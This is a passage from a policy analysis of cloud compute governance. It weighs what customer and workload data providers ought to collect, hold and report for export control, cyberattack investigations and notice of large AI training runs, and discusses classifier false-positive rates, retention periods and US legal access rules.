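| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
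| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Customer content | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

Billing data reveal little about individual people and are the hardest to fake, since a customer who wants to use 1,000 chips has to order 1,000 chips. Customer details are the most personal and the least reliable, which makes it easier for an authority to limit the personal data it collects and still get reliable information.

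Billing data give only a rough idea of how large a job is. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days at 34 percent of their rated speed. But at 34 percent of Nvidia's published speed, that cluster would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and roughly 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. Developers also rent chips for experiments, not only for the final run. Egan and Heim put the total at two to four times the computing that goes into the finished model, so a customer that has used 10^26 operations may have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. Errors of this size matter a great deal to a customer near a legal threshold, though not much for picking out the few largest customers.

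The bill also doesn't show whether the customer trained a model. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run to be recognizable because it would use tens of thousands of chips fairly constantly, with regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic with the internet. A chatbot, by contrast, exchanges data with its users all day.

### Can measurements show what a job is?

Heim and colleagues warned that the tests available to them covered few hardware configurations. Research published in 2026 covers more, although the researchers still ran the test jobs themselves.

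The largest set of real measurements comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use. The 1,404 runs on nine chip models included 867 of training, 352 of inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, then sorted 30-second stretches into training and everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the rest. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised as something else, but the classifier had usually learned from other examples of the same disguise, and it did worse on unfamiliar ones.

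Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. It scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken detections and counts each kind of work equally. The most useful clue was the updating of the model's weights during training, a quieter phase that inference doesn't have. However, the inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers, which is much of what a chatbot does. The study also tested only one chip, so its results may not hold for a cluster of thousands.

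A meter for a whole building would be simpler to install. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and wrote a program to follow the rhythm as it drifts. Using five-minute windows, the program detected at least 96 percent of openly run training and raised false alarms in 1 percent of windows without a main training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

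These results are less certain than those from real chips, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a working data center and built their own model of how inference uses power. They also point out that harmless work, such as running a model over a large batch of questions overnight, can produce the same rhythm. The more basic problem for a compute provider with many tenants is that the meter doesn't show which customer is training or how large the run is.

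Detailed measurements can also expose customer content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals from chips to recover a model's structure and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from traces of a model's internal routing. Whether measurements reveal only workload metadata or also customer content therefore depends partly on how often they are taken. Gargiulo and Kulp took about 10 million readings a second, but their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent when they kept one reading in 256. A rule could therefore cap the sampling rate with little loss of accuracy, and require providers to keep the classifier's output and delete the readings.

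Even a good classifier may not stay useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as they grow more alike. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because a model generates many answers and the developer then updates its weights based on the results. Chip count and hours would remain useful because they measure the size of any job, whatever its type.

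### Order details or a full log?

Egan and Heim believe a provider can oversee large workloads using what the customer specified in its order: the number of chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips connect. The provider would not look at code, data or readings from inside the system. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) partly supports them. It lists the scale and configuration of the hardware among the valuable clues to what a job is, but relies on measurements for finer distinctions.

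Egan and Heim's proposal would require little information about workloads but more about people. Their list of possible requirements includes a company's directors and board members, and each beneficial owner's home address, place of birth and government identification number. They meant the list for a small number of very large customers and wanted to consult the industry on it. If a government applied it to everyone who rents a server, the government would collect more personal data than it would under the American draft rule.

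*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) makes the opposing proposal, which would let governments halt AI training above a set size. Providers would verify large customers, document their intended projects and log "all access and usage patterns" under each user's identity, and regulators would inspect the logs. The proposal does not define usage patterns, which could mean anything from monthly chip-hours to second-by-second readings. It also does not make clear whether providers would log customers below the threshold.

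The decisive fact for export enforcement is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and neither an order form nor a usage log contains it. A log can help if a customer hides its ownership, for instance when a company registered in Singapore always logs in from Shanghai. Egan and Heim include such logins among their warning signs, so here they too go beyond the order. But the provider could make this check by recording the country of each login instead of keeping every IP address. Neither method would work if the customer disguised its location.

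Order details are almost useless for investigating cyberattacks, since the attacker may have rented only one cheap server. Records of how busy the chips were would not help find the attacker either. Investigators need to know who logged in, from where and when, so Al Ramiah and colleagues are right that access logs matter for this purpose. However, their identity checks cover only customers who rent a lot of computing power.

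Both proposals are mainly meant to give notice of large training runs. The order shows whether a customer could have carried out such a run, and Egan and Heim would then ask the customer what it is doing. They admit that a provider may struggle to verify the answer. Al Ramiah and colleagues could reply that a regulator should not rely on a summary it can't check, especially if the customer has a reason to lie. This is a good reason to keep the billing records behind a report, so that an auditor can recalculate the estimate. It does not justify recording every login, which reveals where the engineers work but not how many operations the chips performed.

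Egan and Heim's approach is therefore better for training runs, and for export control as long as someone establishes ownership. Investigating attacks requires different records, mostly about much smaller customers.

### The fields one by one

The table below shows whether each field is required for one of the three purposes and whether less detail would be enough. It adds the parent company's headquarters, because a beneficial owner's name doesn't show where the parent is based.

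| Field | Which purpose needs it? | Would a coarser version do? | Hold, report or never collect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal name | All three | No | Hold, and include in any report |
| Beneficial owner | Sanctions; sometimes attacks | Usually name and year of birth | Hold; report a match with a sanctions list |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Export control | Yes, the country | Hold; report when a license is necessary |
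| Payment instrument | Attacks | Yes, for linking accounts | Hold; disclose on request |
| IP access log | Attacks; sometimes hidden ownership | Country of login for ownership checks, but not for attacks | Hold; disclose the relevant dates on request |
| Chip count and duration | Export control (count only); training notice | Yes, a range, except near a threshold | Hold; report the count when a license is necessary |
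| Estimated operations | Training notice | Yes, a rounded figure | Report when a run crosses the threshold |
| Purpose statement | Training notice; some export exemptions | Yes, one of a few categories | Hold; include the category in a training report |
| Security history | None, if it comes from the provider | Not needed | Never collect |
| Customer content | None as a routine matter | Not needed | Never collect for reporting |

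Many people share a name with someone on a sanctions list, so checking names alone would block innocent customers. Checking the year of birth as well would clear most of them. The provider could ask for a full date of birth or an identity document only in the remaining doubtful cases, instead of storing every customer's home address and identity number in advance.

A provider can let investigators link accounts through payment details by storing a code that is always the same for a particular card but can't be used to buy anything. The code won't identify the cardholder, so an investigator who needs a name would have to ask the company that processed the payment. This takes longer, but a thief who copies the provider's files gets no card numbers.

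It is difficult to store an IP address in less detail and keep it useful. Many people can share one address, so an investigator may need the exact time of a connection to find the right person. If the provider kept only the country, the record would no longer help to trace an attack. It is better to restrict which entries the provider discloses.

A customer can state its purpose in a minute if the form offers a few choices, such as training, inference, scientific computing and recommender systems. Even a false statement is useful, because the provider can compare it with the order. If a customer says it runs a small website but rents 20,000 connected chips, the provider has a reason to ask questions before it files a report. Requiring a longer description would have limited value, because a dishonest customer can write a convincing one, and it may reveal an honest customer's product plans.

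The strongest reason to collect a customer's security history is that thieves could steal a powerful model from a careless developer, a risk someone in government may well need to know about. The authority can ask the customer for this history directly once it has notice of the run. If the cloud provider collects it first, the provider, which may sell competing AI models, learns about its customer's weaknesses.

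Investigators need customer content in some criminal cases, such as a copy of the server an attacker used, and they can ask a court for it. A reporting scheme that collected content in advance would expose every customer's work to help with a handful of investigations, and would be hard to defend under the European test of strict necessity.

### What would the start-up's provider report?

The Brazilian start-up, with 1,000 H100 chips for 60 days, would appear in none of the three kinds of report. Its parent is not in a restricted country, nobody has launched an attack from its machines, and its computation is far below the 10^26-operation threshold used here. The provider would check the names of the company and its owners against the sanctions lists and record the date and result, but would not send this record to officials.

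Changing one fact at a time shows how short each report could be.

- **Export control.** The provider serves the start-up from a data center outside the United States, and the ultimate parent turns out to be in Shanghai. The report needs the start-up's name, the parent's name and country, the chip model and the number of chips. It doesn't need the rental period, which the export threshold ignores.
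- **Cyberattack.** A hospital traces an intrusion to one of the start-up's machines. The investigator gives the provider the machine's address and the time. The provider returns the account holder's name, a contact and the logins for that day and the day before.
- **Large training run.** The start-up rents 50,000 chips instead of 1,000, which brings its total to about 10^26 operations. The report needs its name, a contact, the rounded estimate, the start and end dates and the word "training".

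In the cyberattack case, twelve engineers who each log in twice a day produce 48 entries over two days, out of 1,440 for the whole rental. A small first request also makes sense because the start-up may be a victim. If an intruder stole an engineer's password, the relevant login is probably among the 48, and the investigator does not need the company's payment records or the other engineers' movements over two months.

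The training report leaves out the owners, payment details and IP addresses that the American draft would have included. Officials who have doubts about the company can ask for its ownership file, which the provider holds. This adds a delay of perhaps a few days, which seems acceptable for a two-month training run if the report arrives near the beginning.

### Thresholds and false reports

A threshold is the simplest way to limit data, because the provider sends nothing about anyone below it. It works best if few customers are close to it. Egan and Heim expected in 2023 that most customers would use far less than the threshold and a few would use far more. They proposed warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold so that the provider could finish its identity checks before a customer crossed it. The provider could keep those warnings inside the company, since a customer at 80 percent has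 not done anything reportable.

How a provider counts operations affects which customers cross the reporting threshold. If the provider counts the maximum its chips could have performed, a customer that runs them at 40 percent of rated speed reaches a threshold of 10^26 operations after performing only 4 × 10^25. The rule should either specify an assumed speed or let the customer show that its real total was lower.

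A fixed threshold covers more customers as computing use grows. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that it can also miss more of the models it was meant to cover, as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. They want experts to revise the threshold using tests of what models can do. Lowering it brings in more ordinary companies, so the government should estimate how many before each change.

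Thresholds also protect against false positives from classifiers. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4 percent of the stretches that the classifier flagged as training really were training, partly because more than half of the runs were training runs. Very large training runs are rare among a provider's customers, so at the same error rates a much smaller share of flags would be correct.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers who use AI chips, and 10 of them are doing very large training runs. Suppose also that the provider checks each customer once for such runs, using a classifier as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's.

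- Very large runs that it finds: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 9.9
- Other customers that it flags by mistake: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 306) ≈ 3 percent

The provider would report about 31 innocent customers for every real case. To make even half of the flags correct, it would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 3.06 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the provider first uses its billing records to exclude every customer who has not rented enough chips for a very large run. If 40 customers remain, including the same 10, the result improves greatly.

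- Very large runs that it finds: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 9.9
- Other customers that it flags by mistake: 30 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.9
- Share of flags that are correct: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 0.9) ≈ 92 percent

The size check accounts for the whole improvement, and it uses no chip readings. It also means the provider doesn't have to monitor the other 9,960 customers.

Running the classifier on everyone would be even worse than the first calculation suggests. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognizes training of any size, so it would also correctly flag every student who trains a small model. A provider that monitors continuously would also classify each customer's activity many times. A day contains 2,880 30-second stretches, and if the classifier misclassified 3.06 percent of them, a customer who never trained anything would set off 88 false alarms a day. Combining many readings before deciding reduces the errors, and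 Kimpson and colleagues tested a method of doing this over a whole day. They caution that false alarms in a real building may come in clusters, because a job that resembles training at noon will probably still resemble it an hour later.

A false alarm also does less harm if it doesn't lead straight to a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider first ask customers with suitable hardware what they intend to do, then use the classifier to check the answer and follow up when the result is uncertain. An employee of a provider with 40 large customers can telephone the one the classifier got wrong, but a provider facing 306 mistakes would be tempted to report them all and leave the government to check them, as banks do.

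### When a customer uses several providers

Short reports have a serious weakness because each provider sees only its own share of a customer's activity. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations in 60 days without being reported. It rents 12,500 H100s from each of four providers, and each provider sees about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. No one learns of the run, even though all four records are accurate.

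Splitting a training run across separate sites is technically easier than it was when Egan and Heim wrote. They argued that developers prefer one large, closely connected cluster because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite more recent research from Google DeepMind, in which training spread over separate sites needed about a hundredth of the usual connection speed and produced comparable models. A developer who split a run four ways would still have to manage four contracts and four sets of machines.

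To solve the problem this objection raises, someone has to add up each provider's share of the run. Longer logs at each provider would not help. If a run were split evenly across four providers, each would see only a quarter of it, even with complete logs of every login and every chip. Adding up the shares requires the customer's corporate identity and a total from each provider, both of which are already in the billing and ownership files.

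Linkage can therefore be limited to a few facts about a few customers. Providers could pass on the registration number of a customer's ultimate parent, the number of operations the customer ran over the past twelve months and the largest number of chips it used at once. They would do this only for customers above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold. That is roughly what 4,800 H100s perform in 60 days at 40 percent of their rated speed. The start-up with 1,000 chips would not be included. All four of the developer's providers would pass on its figures, which would add up to more than 10^26 operations. The developer would have to split its work among at least eleven providers to stay below 10^25 operations at each.

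The number of chips helps an authority detect a different trick that Heim and colleagues describe, in which a developer trains part of a model with one provider, then moves the unfinished model to the next. If the developer rents 50,000 chips for five days at each of twelve providers, each provider supplies less than 10^25 operations, but the size of the cluster reveals the trick. Heim and colleagues also want providers to standardize their reporting, because otherwise one might report the maximum number of operations and another the measured number for identical rentals.

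The body that adds up the shares would hold a commercially valuable list, so it should inform the authority only when a total crosses the threshold. Cryptographic methods may let providers compare customers without showing each other their lists. Cyberattack investigations don't need a standing list, because an investigator who finds a suspicious login address or payment code at one provider can ask the others whether they have seen it.

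Limited linkage fails when a training run is split among companies and no provider has discovered that they have the same owner. More usage data could help, because the parts of the run have to exchange results and providers already meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. If two apparently unconnected customers send each other enormous amounts of data for weeks, their providers have grounds to look again at who owns them. The providers need the daily volume of traffic between the clusters, not its contents, and only for customers large enough to carry out a substantial part of the run.

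## How long should the records be kept?

Judging by telephone data, login and payment records probably lose most of their value to investigators within about two years. A short summary of a very large training run may stay useful longer, because people can keep using a model for years after its developer closes the cloud account. A law needs more than one retention limit, because several copies of a record usually exist and a single limit may apply to only one of them.

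### Four clocks

Suppose the Brazilian start-up rents 50,000 chips on January 1, 2027, enough for the provider to report a training run, and closes its account on March 1. Four kinds of copy could then exist, each with its own retention period.

| Copy | What starts the clock | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's held record | The start-up closes its account | The draft cloud rule allows deletion after two years but never requires it |
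| Commerce's copy of the training report | Commerce receives the report | The draft gives no date |
| Records frozen for an investigation | An official asks for them | The official releases them |
| Backups, and copies passed to other agencies | Each backup or transfer | The backup cycle, or the other agency's own rules |

The two-year minimum applies only to the first row. The provider could delete its file on March 1, 2029, but Commerce would still have the owners' names, card details and IP addresses from the training report. If the provider had backed up its systems the night before and kept backups for 90 days, another copy would last until May 29. If Commerce had sent the report to the FBI, the FBI would keep that copy under its own retention rules.

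A freeze on deletion can keep records longest of all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, part of the export regulations, bars a company from destroying a record that any government agency has requested, even informally, until that agency authorizes it in writing, including after the normal retention period has ended. The rule sets no deadline for the agency to release the record, so a telephone call in 2029 could still prevent a company from deleting a customer's file in 2040. Investigators need to be able to freeze records, because a company could otherwise destroy evidence as soon as it heard of a case. But the freeze could lapse after six months, for example, unless the agency renewed it in writing.

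Article 19 of the GDPR offers a partial model for copies passed to others. An organization that erases personal data must tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A cloud rule could go further and require every copy to carry the original deletion date.

### Periods in current law

The draft's two years are short by the standards of similar records.

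| Records | Minimum period | What starts the clock | Maximum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft cloud rule: identity files (not in force) | 2 years | The customer closes the account or last uses it | None |
| United States banks: identifying information | 5 years | The customer closes the account | None |
| United States banks: how the bank verified identity | 5 years | The bank makes the record | None |
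| EU anti-money-laundering records | 5 years | The business relationship ends, or a one-off transaction takes place | 5 years, or up to 10 if national law allows |
| United States export controls | 5 years | The latest of several events, such as export or diversion | None |
| United States sanctions | 10 years | The transaction takes place, or the government unblocks the property | None |

Only the EU rule requires anyone to delete records. From July 2027, a new EU regulation will replace it, keeping the five-year retention period and letting authorities require up to five more years case by case.

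The starting event can matter more than the number of years. American banks must keep a customer's name and address for five years after the account closes, but they need to keep their notes on which documents they checked for only five years after making them. If a customer stays ten years, the bank can delete those notes while the account is still open. The cloud draft would start the retention period for every record, including each login entry, when the account closes.

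Companies may have to keep export records for much longer than five years, because the five-year period runs from the latest of the export, any known later transfer or diversion, and any other end of the transaction. The export regulations count a change in an item's use or user within the same country as a transfer. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule covers such changes even when the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. If a data center received chips in January 2027 and started renting them to a Chinese-owned company in January 2031, it would have to keep the records until January 2036. A data center that often changed customers in this way might never reach the end of the period. The November rule also amended the recordkeeping part of the export regulations, so companies need to check the current text before they delete any records.

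When several retention rules cover the same document, the longest retention period usually applies. Under the Census Bureau's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, exporters must keep shipping documents for five years, or longer if another agency's rules require it. They must keep their own copies even though the bureau has an electronic one.

### Limitation periods

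A limitation period is the time the government has to start a case after a violation. In April 2024, Congress doubled this period from five to ten years for violations of two laws behind American sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the Trading with the Enemy Act. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces sanctions, then doubled the time that records must be kept to match, as OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) explains.

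OFAC received three relevant comments and changed nothing in response. One commenter pointed out that EU law requires banks to delete after five years the same records that OFAC wants them to keep for ten. A bank subject to both laws therefore has to break one of them. OFAC acknowledged the "potential tension" and replied that its enforcement guidelines take conflicts of law into account when it assesses an apparent violation.

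The ten-year requirement could also apply to cloud providers. According to Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Extends Recordkeeping Requirement for Economic Sanctions Compliance to 10 Years*, the duty covers everyone who engages in a transaction subject to the sanctions regulations. An ordinary rental to a Brazilian start-up is not obviously such a transaction. But a provider might learn years later that one of the start-up's owners was on a sanctions list, and it can't know in advance which customers will pose this problem. The provider's safest option is therefore to keep every customer's file for ten years, even though this is the worst option for customers.

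The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft cloud rule, which a database of AI laws lists as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), has the same problem. Commerce published it three months before Congress extended the limitation period. If Commerce adopted the rule today, a provider could delete a customer's file after two years and be accused in the ninth year of never having checked the customer. The rule's penalties come from IEEPA, which sets the maximum civil penalty at the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the start-up's original rental of 1.44 million chip-hours would cost $2.88 million, so the penalty could reach $5.76 million.

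Records are often matched to the limitation period because a law is hard to enforce once the evidence has gone, but that period is set for the slowest case, so every customer's file has to be kept for that long. A provider could instead keep a short certificate for ten years, giving the date, method and result of its check, and delete the passport details and login times much earlier. The certificate would have to count as proof under the rule, or no careful provider would rely on it.

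### What may an agency destroy?

Commerce could not limit how long it keeps its own copies just by promising in the cloud rule to delete them, because the Federal Records Act generally requires agencies to have a records schedule before they destroy records. A schedule labels each type of record as permanent, which means it eventually goes to the National Archives, or temporary, which means the agency destroys it after a set period.

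The agency requests a schedule by proposing a retention period. Staff at the National Archives then assess how long the records will matter to the government's work, to people's legal rights and to historians. The public can comment, and the Archivist of the United States makes the final decision. General schedules cover records that every agency has, such as payroll files, but reports on AI training would probably need their own schedule.

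An agency has to keep a record until a schedule covers it. If Commerce began collecting training reports but never wrote a schedule, it would keep them indefinitely without anyone having decided to. Commerce could avoid this by proposing the schedule together with the final rule, when companies are paying attention and can comment on both.

A schedule is weaker protection than a retention limit set by statute. The agency can keep records past the destruction date in special circumstances, and the Federal Records Act gives customers no right to sue if the agency deletes them late. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to publish their retention practices for many files about individuals, but it protects only American citizens and permanent residents, and most of the people named in the training reports would be neither.

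### How old are the data that investigators request?

The most often cited figures come from the European Commission's *Evaluation report on the Data Retention Directive (Directive 2006/24/EC)* (2011), which covers the telecom storage law that the Court of Justice struck down in 2014. *Data Retention*, a summary by the German think tank cep, gives the main results for 19 countries in 2008 and 2009. Of about 2.6 million requests, more than 70 percent were for data at most three months old, and more than 90 percent were for data at most six months old.

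These figures are old, and they exaggerate how much police preferred recent data. Some countries required only six months of storage, so their police could rarely have obtained anything older.

Australia publishes much newer figures. Its telecom companies must keep most records for two years, and subscriber details for two years after an account closes. The Department of Home Affairs' *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 Annual Report 2024–25* shows how old the data were each time an agency authorized access.

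| Age of the data | Authorizations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 272,692 | 86.8% |
| 3–6 months | 14,348 | 4.6% |
| 6–12 months | 13,535 | 4.3% |
| 12–24 months | 9,091 | 2.9% |
| More than 24 months | 4,348 | 1.4% |

The department records requests for current information, such as who holds a telephone number today, as zero months old and counts them in the top row. Including these, 91 percent of requests were for data under six months old, almost the same as in Europe. Excluding the top row leaves 41,322 authorizations. About a third of those were for data more than a year old, and about a tenth for data more than two years old.

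The averages also hide large differences between agencies. Victoria Police made 43 percent of all authorizations, and only 0.4 percent of its requests were for data more than two years old. The share was 6 percent for the Australian Federal Police, 46 percent (27 of 59 requests) for the competition regulator, and 52 percent (173 of 330) for the anti-corruption commission in New South Wales. Export-control cases probably resemble the last two agencies' cases more than ordinary police work, because they involve hidden ownership and paperwork that looks normal until someone examines it.

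The Australian figures allow a rough estimate of how fast demand falls:

- Requests for data 3–6 months old: 14,348
- Requests for data 21–24 months old, 18 months later on average: 1,503
- Ratio: 14,348 ÷ 1,503 ≈ 9.5, or about 3.3 halvings
- Time for demand to halve: 18 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 5.5 months

The decline in requests slows as the data gets older. There were 1,535 requests for data 18–21 months old, only slightly more than for data 21–24 months old. If demand had kept halving every 5.5 months, there would have been about 3,300 requests for data more than two years old, but there were 4,348, even though companies no longer had to keep much of it. A small number of slow cases seem to need very old records.

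These figures are all counts of requests, so they don't measure whether the data helped. One old record that solves a case may be worth more than a thousand routine lookups.

### Do compute cases differ?

Investigations of attacks launched from small rented servers most resemble the telephone cases, because investigators usually ask for login records soon after the victim notices, but some victims notice late. If an investigator had waited until the scale of the email intrusion at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency became public and then traced it to a rented server, the first logins would have been about two years old.

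Models can stay in use for years after they are trained. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and kept it in ChatGPT until April 2025, 32 months later. If a foreign developer had trained such a model on rented chips and then closed its account, the draft's two-year minimum for keeping records would have expired while the model was still in wide use. A model whose weights anyone can download may never go out of use. The U.S. Department of Commerce used a longer period elsewhere in the draft, where it proposed that training reports cover thefts of model weights over the previous four years.

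However, a report's value as an early warning disappears quickly. Egan and Heim's figure for the growth of training compute implies that it doubles about every six months. At that pace, a run that matched the largest in the world would be a sixteenth the size of the largest two years later, and officials watching for sudden jumps in capability would have little reason to look at it.

Years after a training run, it may still be useful to know who trained the model, when, and with roughly how much computing. One line can record this, so the long life of models justifies keeping only that small part of the record longer. The provider can't tell when a model goes out of use, so it would be easier to start a fixed retention period at the end of the run, with a review before the authority extends it.

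### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how the main quantities fit together. The numbers in it are invented. Suppose that keeping a record for one more month has an expected value to investigators, which starts at v and falls at a steady rate k. Keeping it also causes an expected harm, c, from leaks and misuse, which stays the same every month. The record should go when its value has fallen to the level of the harm:

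- Value after t months: v × e^(−kt)
- Point of deletion: v × e^(−kt) = c
- Solved for time: t = ln(v/c) ÷ k

If the value starts at 16 times the harm, it has to halve four times before the two are equal. That takes two years if the half-life is six months, and six years if it is 18 months.

The half-life affects the retention period much more than the ratio of value to harm does. With a six-month half-life, raising the starting ratio from 16 to 32 adds only one halving, which extends the period from 24 months to 30. Doubling the half-life doubles the period. How quickly a record goes stale may therefore matter more than how serious the crimes are or how harmful a leak would be, which people often argue about when they disagree about retention. If the harm exceeds the value from the beginning, nobody should collect the record.

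The assumption of constant harm is doubtful for some fields. A three-year-old chip order is of little use to a competitor, whereas a home address may be as sensitive as ever. If the harm halves every 12 months while the value still halves every six, the ratio of value to harm halves only once a year, and the best time to delete moves from two years to four. This is an argument for keeping chip counts longer than personal details.

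Nobody has measured v for compute records, because the American reporting scheme never took effect and there are no cases to count. Nobody has measured k either. The Australian half-life of 5.5 months is for telephone data, and it describes how often agencies request records, which may fall faster than the records' value. For c, neither the chance that a given file leaks in a given month nor the average damage from a leak is known. Only storage has a published cost figure. The Department of Home Affairs put the Australian industry's cost of complying with data retention at A$37.1 million in 2024–25, about half of which companies recovered from law enforcement agencies.

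The model therefore can't justify choosing two years over three, but it is more useful for testing a proposal. For example, if v is 16 times c, keeping login records for ten years makes sense only if their value halves no faster than every 30 months. The available figures suggest that it halves much faster.

### Designs for deletion

**A fixed ceiling** requires everyone to delete a record by a certain date. It is easy to write into a law, and an auditor can check it by looking for anything older. But investigators lose the records even if a case is only slow, not abandoned. A company hiding its Chinese parent knows the date and only has to avoid suspicion until then. A freeze on deletion helps only if someone suspects the company before the records are deleted. A shorter ceiling for each login, counted from the login itself, and a longer one for ownership would reduce the loss.

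**Staged reduction** removes detail in steps. For a small customer, the provider might keep the full record for a year after the account closes, then a version with codes in place of names for two more years, and after that only a yearly count of customers. For a very large training run, the last stage could be a single line with the developer's name, the dates and the rounded number of operations.

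Investigators lose the name at the second stage, when the slow cases arrive. A provider can partly solve this by generating each code from the customer's registration number with a secret key. If an investigator later asks about a particular company, the provider can generate the code again and look for a match. A thief who takes the records without the key learns no names. However, an investigator who starts with a suspicious pattern needs a separate table linking codes to names to identify the customer, and as long as that table exists, the older records are not very anonymous. The final count can't help with any individual case.

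**Targeted preservation orders** are the "quick freeze" that European campaigners prefer. American investigators can ask a cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90, without going to court. The European orders that became available in August 2026 last 60 days and can be extended by 30.

According to cep, most EU governments already considered this approach inadequate in 2011 because an order comes too late for anything the provider has deleted. Cep adds that for some crimes, especially cybercrime, an investigation can't begin without stored data. This objection is strong for the login records of small accounts, which a provider may have no business reason to keep, but much weaker for large training runs, because providers keep the invoices for years anyway.

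**Destroying encryption keys** covers the backups that the other designs tend to miss. The provider encrypts each customer's records with a separate key for each month and stores the keys apart from the records. When a month's records expire, the provider destroys that month's keys, and every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those on old backup tapes. With 100,000 customers and a two-year retention period, this takes 2.4 million keys, which software can manage. Separate customer keys also let an investigator freeze one company's records without keeping everyone else's.

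Key destruction is attractive because it is fast, but that speed worries investigators because a provider under investigation could destroy years of evidence in a second. A mistake in the deletion software would also be irreversible. Requiring two employees to approve each destruction, and waiting a few days before carrying it out, would lower both risks. Destroying a key also has no effect on copies that somebody has already decrypted. Once Commerce opens a training report and saves it on its own system, the records schedule determines how long that copy is kept.

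## Who should be able to see the records, and with whose permission?

American investigators can obtain most of a cloud customer's identity file with a subpoena, usually without a judge's approval. The statute that allows this also generally forbids providers to volunteer the file to a government agency, so a duty to report customers is hard to reconcile with it. Once a report reaches an agency, current law does little to control which other officials see it. A reporting scheme therefore needs its own access rules, which should require outside approval before an official sees any records the provider still holds.

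### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant obtain

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs government access to records held by companies that carry, store or process data for the public. Congress had email and early data-processing firms in mind, but the act's term "remote computing service" covers computer storage and processing sold to the public over a network, which fits compute providers well. In the U.S. Code, section 2703 (*Required disclosure of customer communications or records*) specifies which legal instrument the government needs to obtain each kind of record.

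| Instrument | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it obtains from the start-up's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Little more than relevance | Name, address, session times, IP addresses, start date, types of service, card or bank account number |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts that make the records seem relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other records, such as machine readings, and probably chip counts and ownership |
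| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Customer content, and everything above |

These tiers don't match how sensitive the data is. Officials can get card numbers and login addresses with a subpoena, but they probably need a judge's order to get chip counts, which are far less personal, unless a court decides that chip counts describe the "types of service utilized".

An export officer with a subpoena could learn which card paid for the chips but might not be able to learn who owns the customer, because ownership is not on the list of records a subpoena covers. The officer also couldn't get a court order just to check a license, because court orders require a criminal investigation.

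The act's text still lets officials obtain some stored content with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first. But a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and prosecutors have generally sought warrants for content since then. Officials don't have to notify the customer when they obtain other records. The provider can ask a judge to narrow an order for an unusually large volume of records, but the customer may never learn of the order.

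### The ban on volunteering records

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act says that a provider "shall not knowingly divulge" a customer's records to a government body. The exceptions include legal process under section 2703, the customer's consent, protection of the provider's property, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. They do not include reports required by an agency's regulation.

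The draft cloud rule conflicted with this ban because its training report would have given Commerce a customer's records without a subpoena or court order. The draft doesn't address the conflict. The government could argue that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which the draft relied, separately authorizes it to demand reports on transactions. No court seems to have decided whether that power overrides the ban. A provider that filed in good faith would have a decent defense against a customer's lawsuit, but it would have to file before knowing whether the disclosure was legal.

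Consent is an easier way around the ban, but it isn't very meaningful. New York City tried it in a law that required home-rental platforms to report on their hosts and let the platforms treat hosts' continued use of the site as consent. In the resulting lawsuit, *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, Engelmayer (2019) was not persuaded that the Stored Communications Act would defeat the law. The platforms' terms already warned hosts that officials might receive their data. But if every cloud provider used the same clause, a start-up that needed 1,000 chips could not refuse consent and still rent them.

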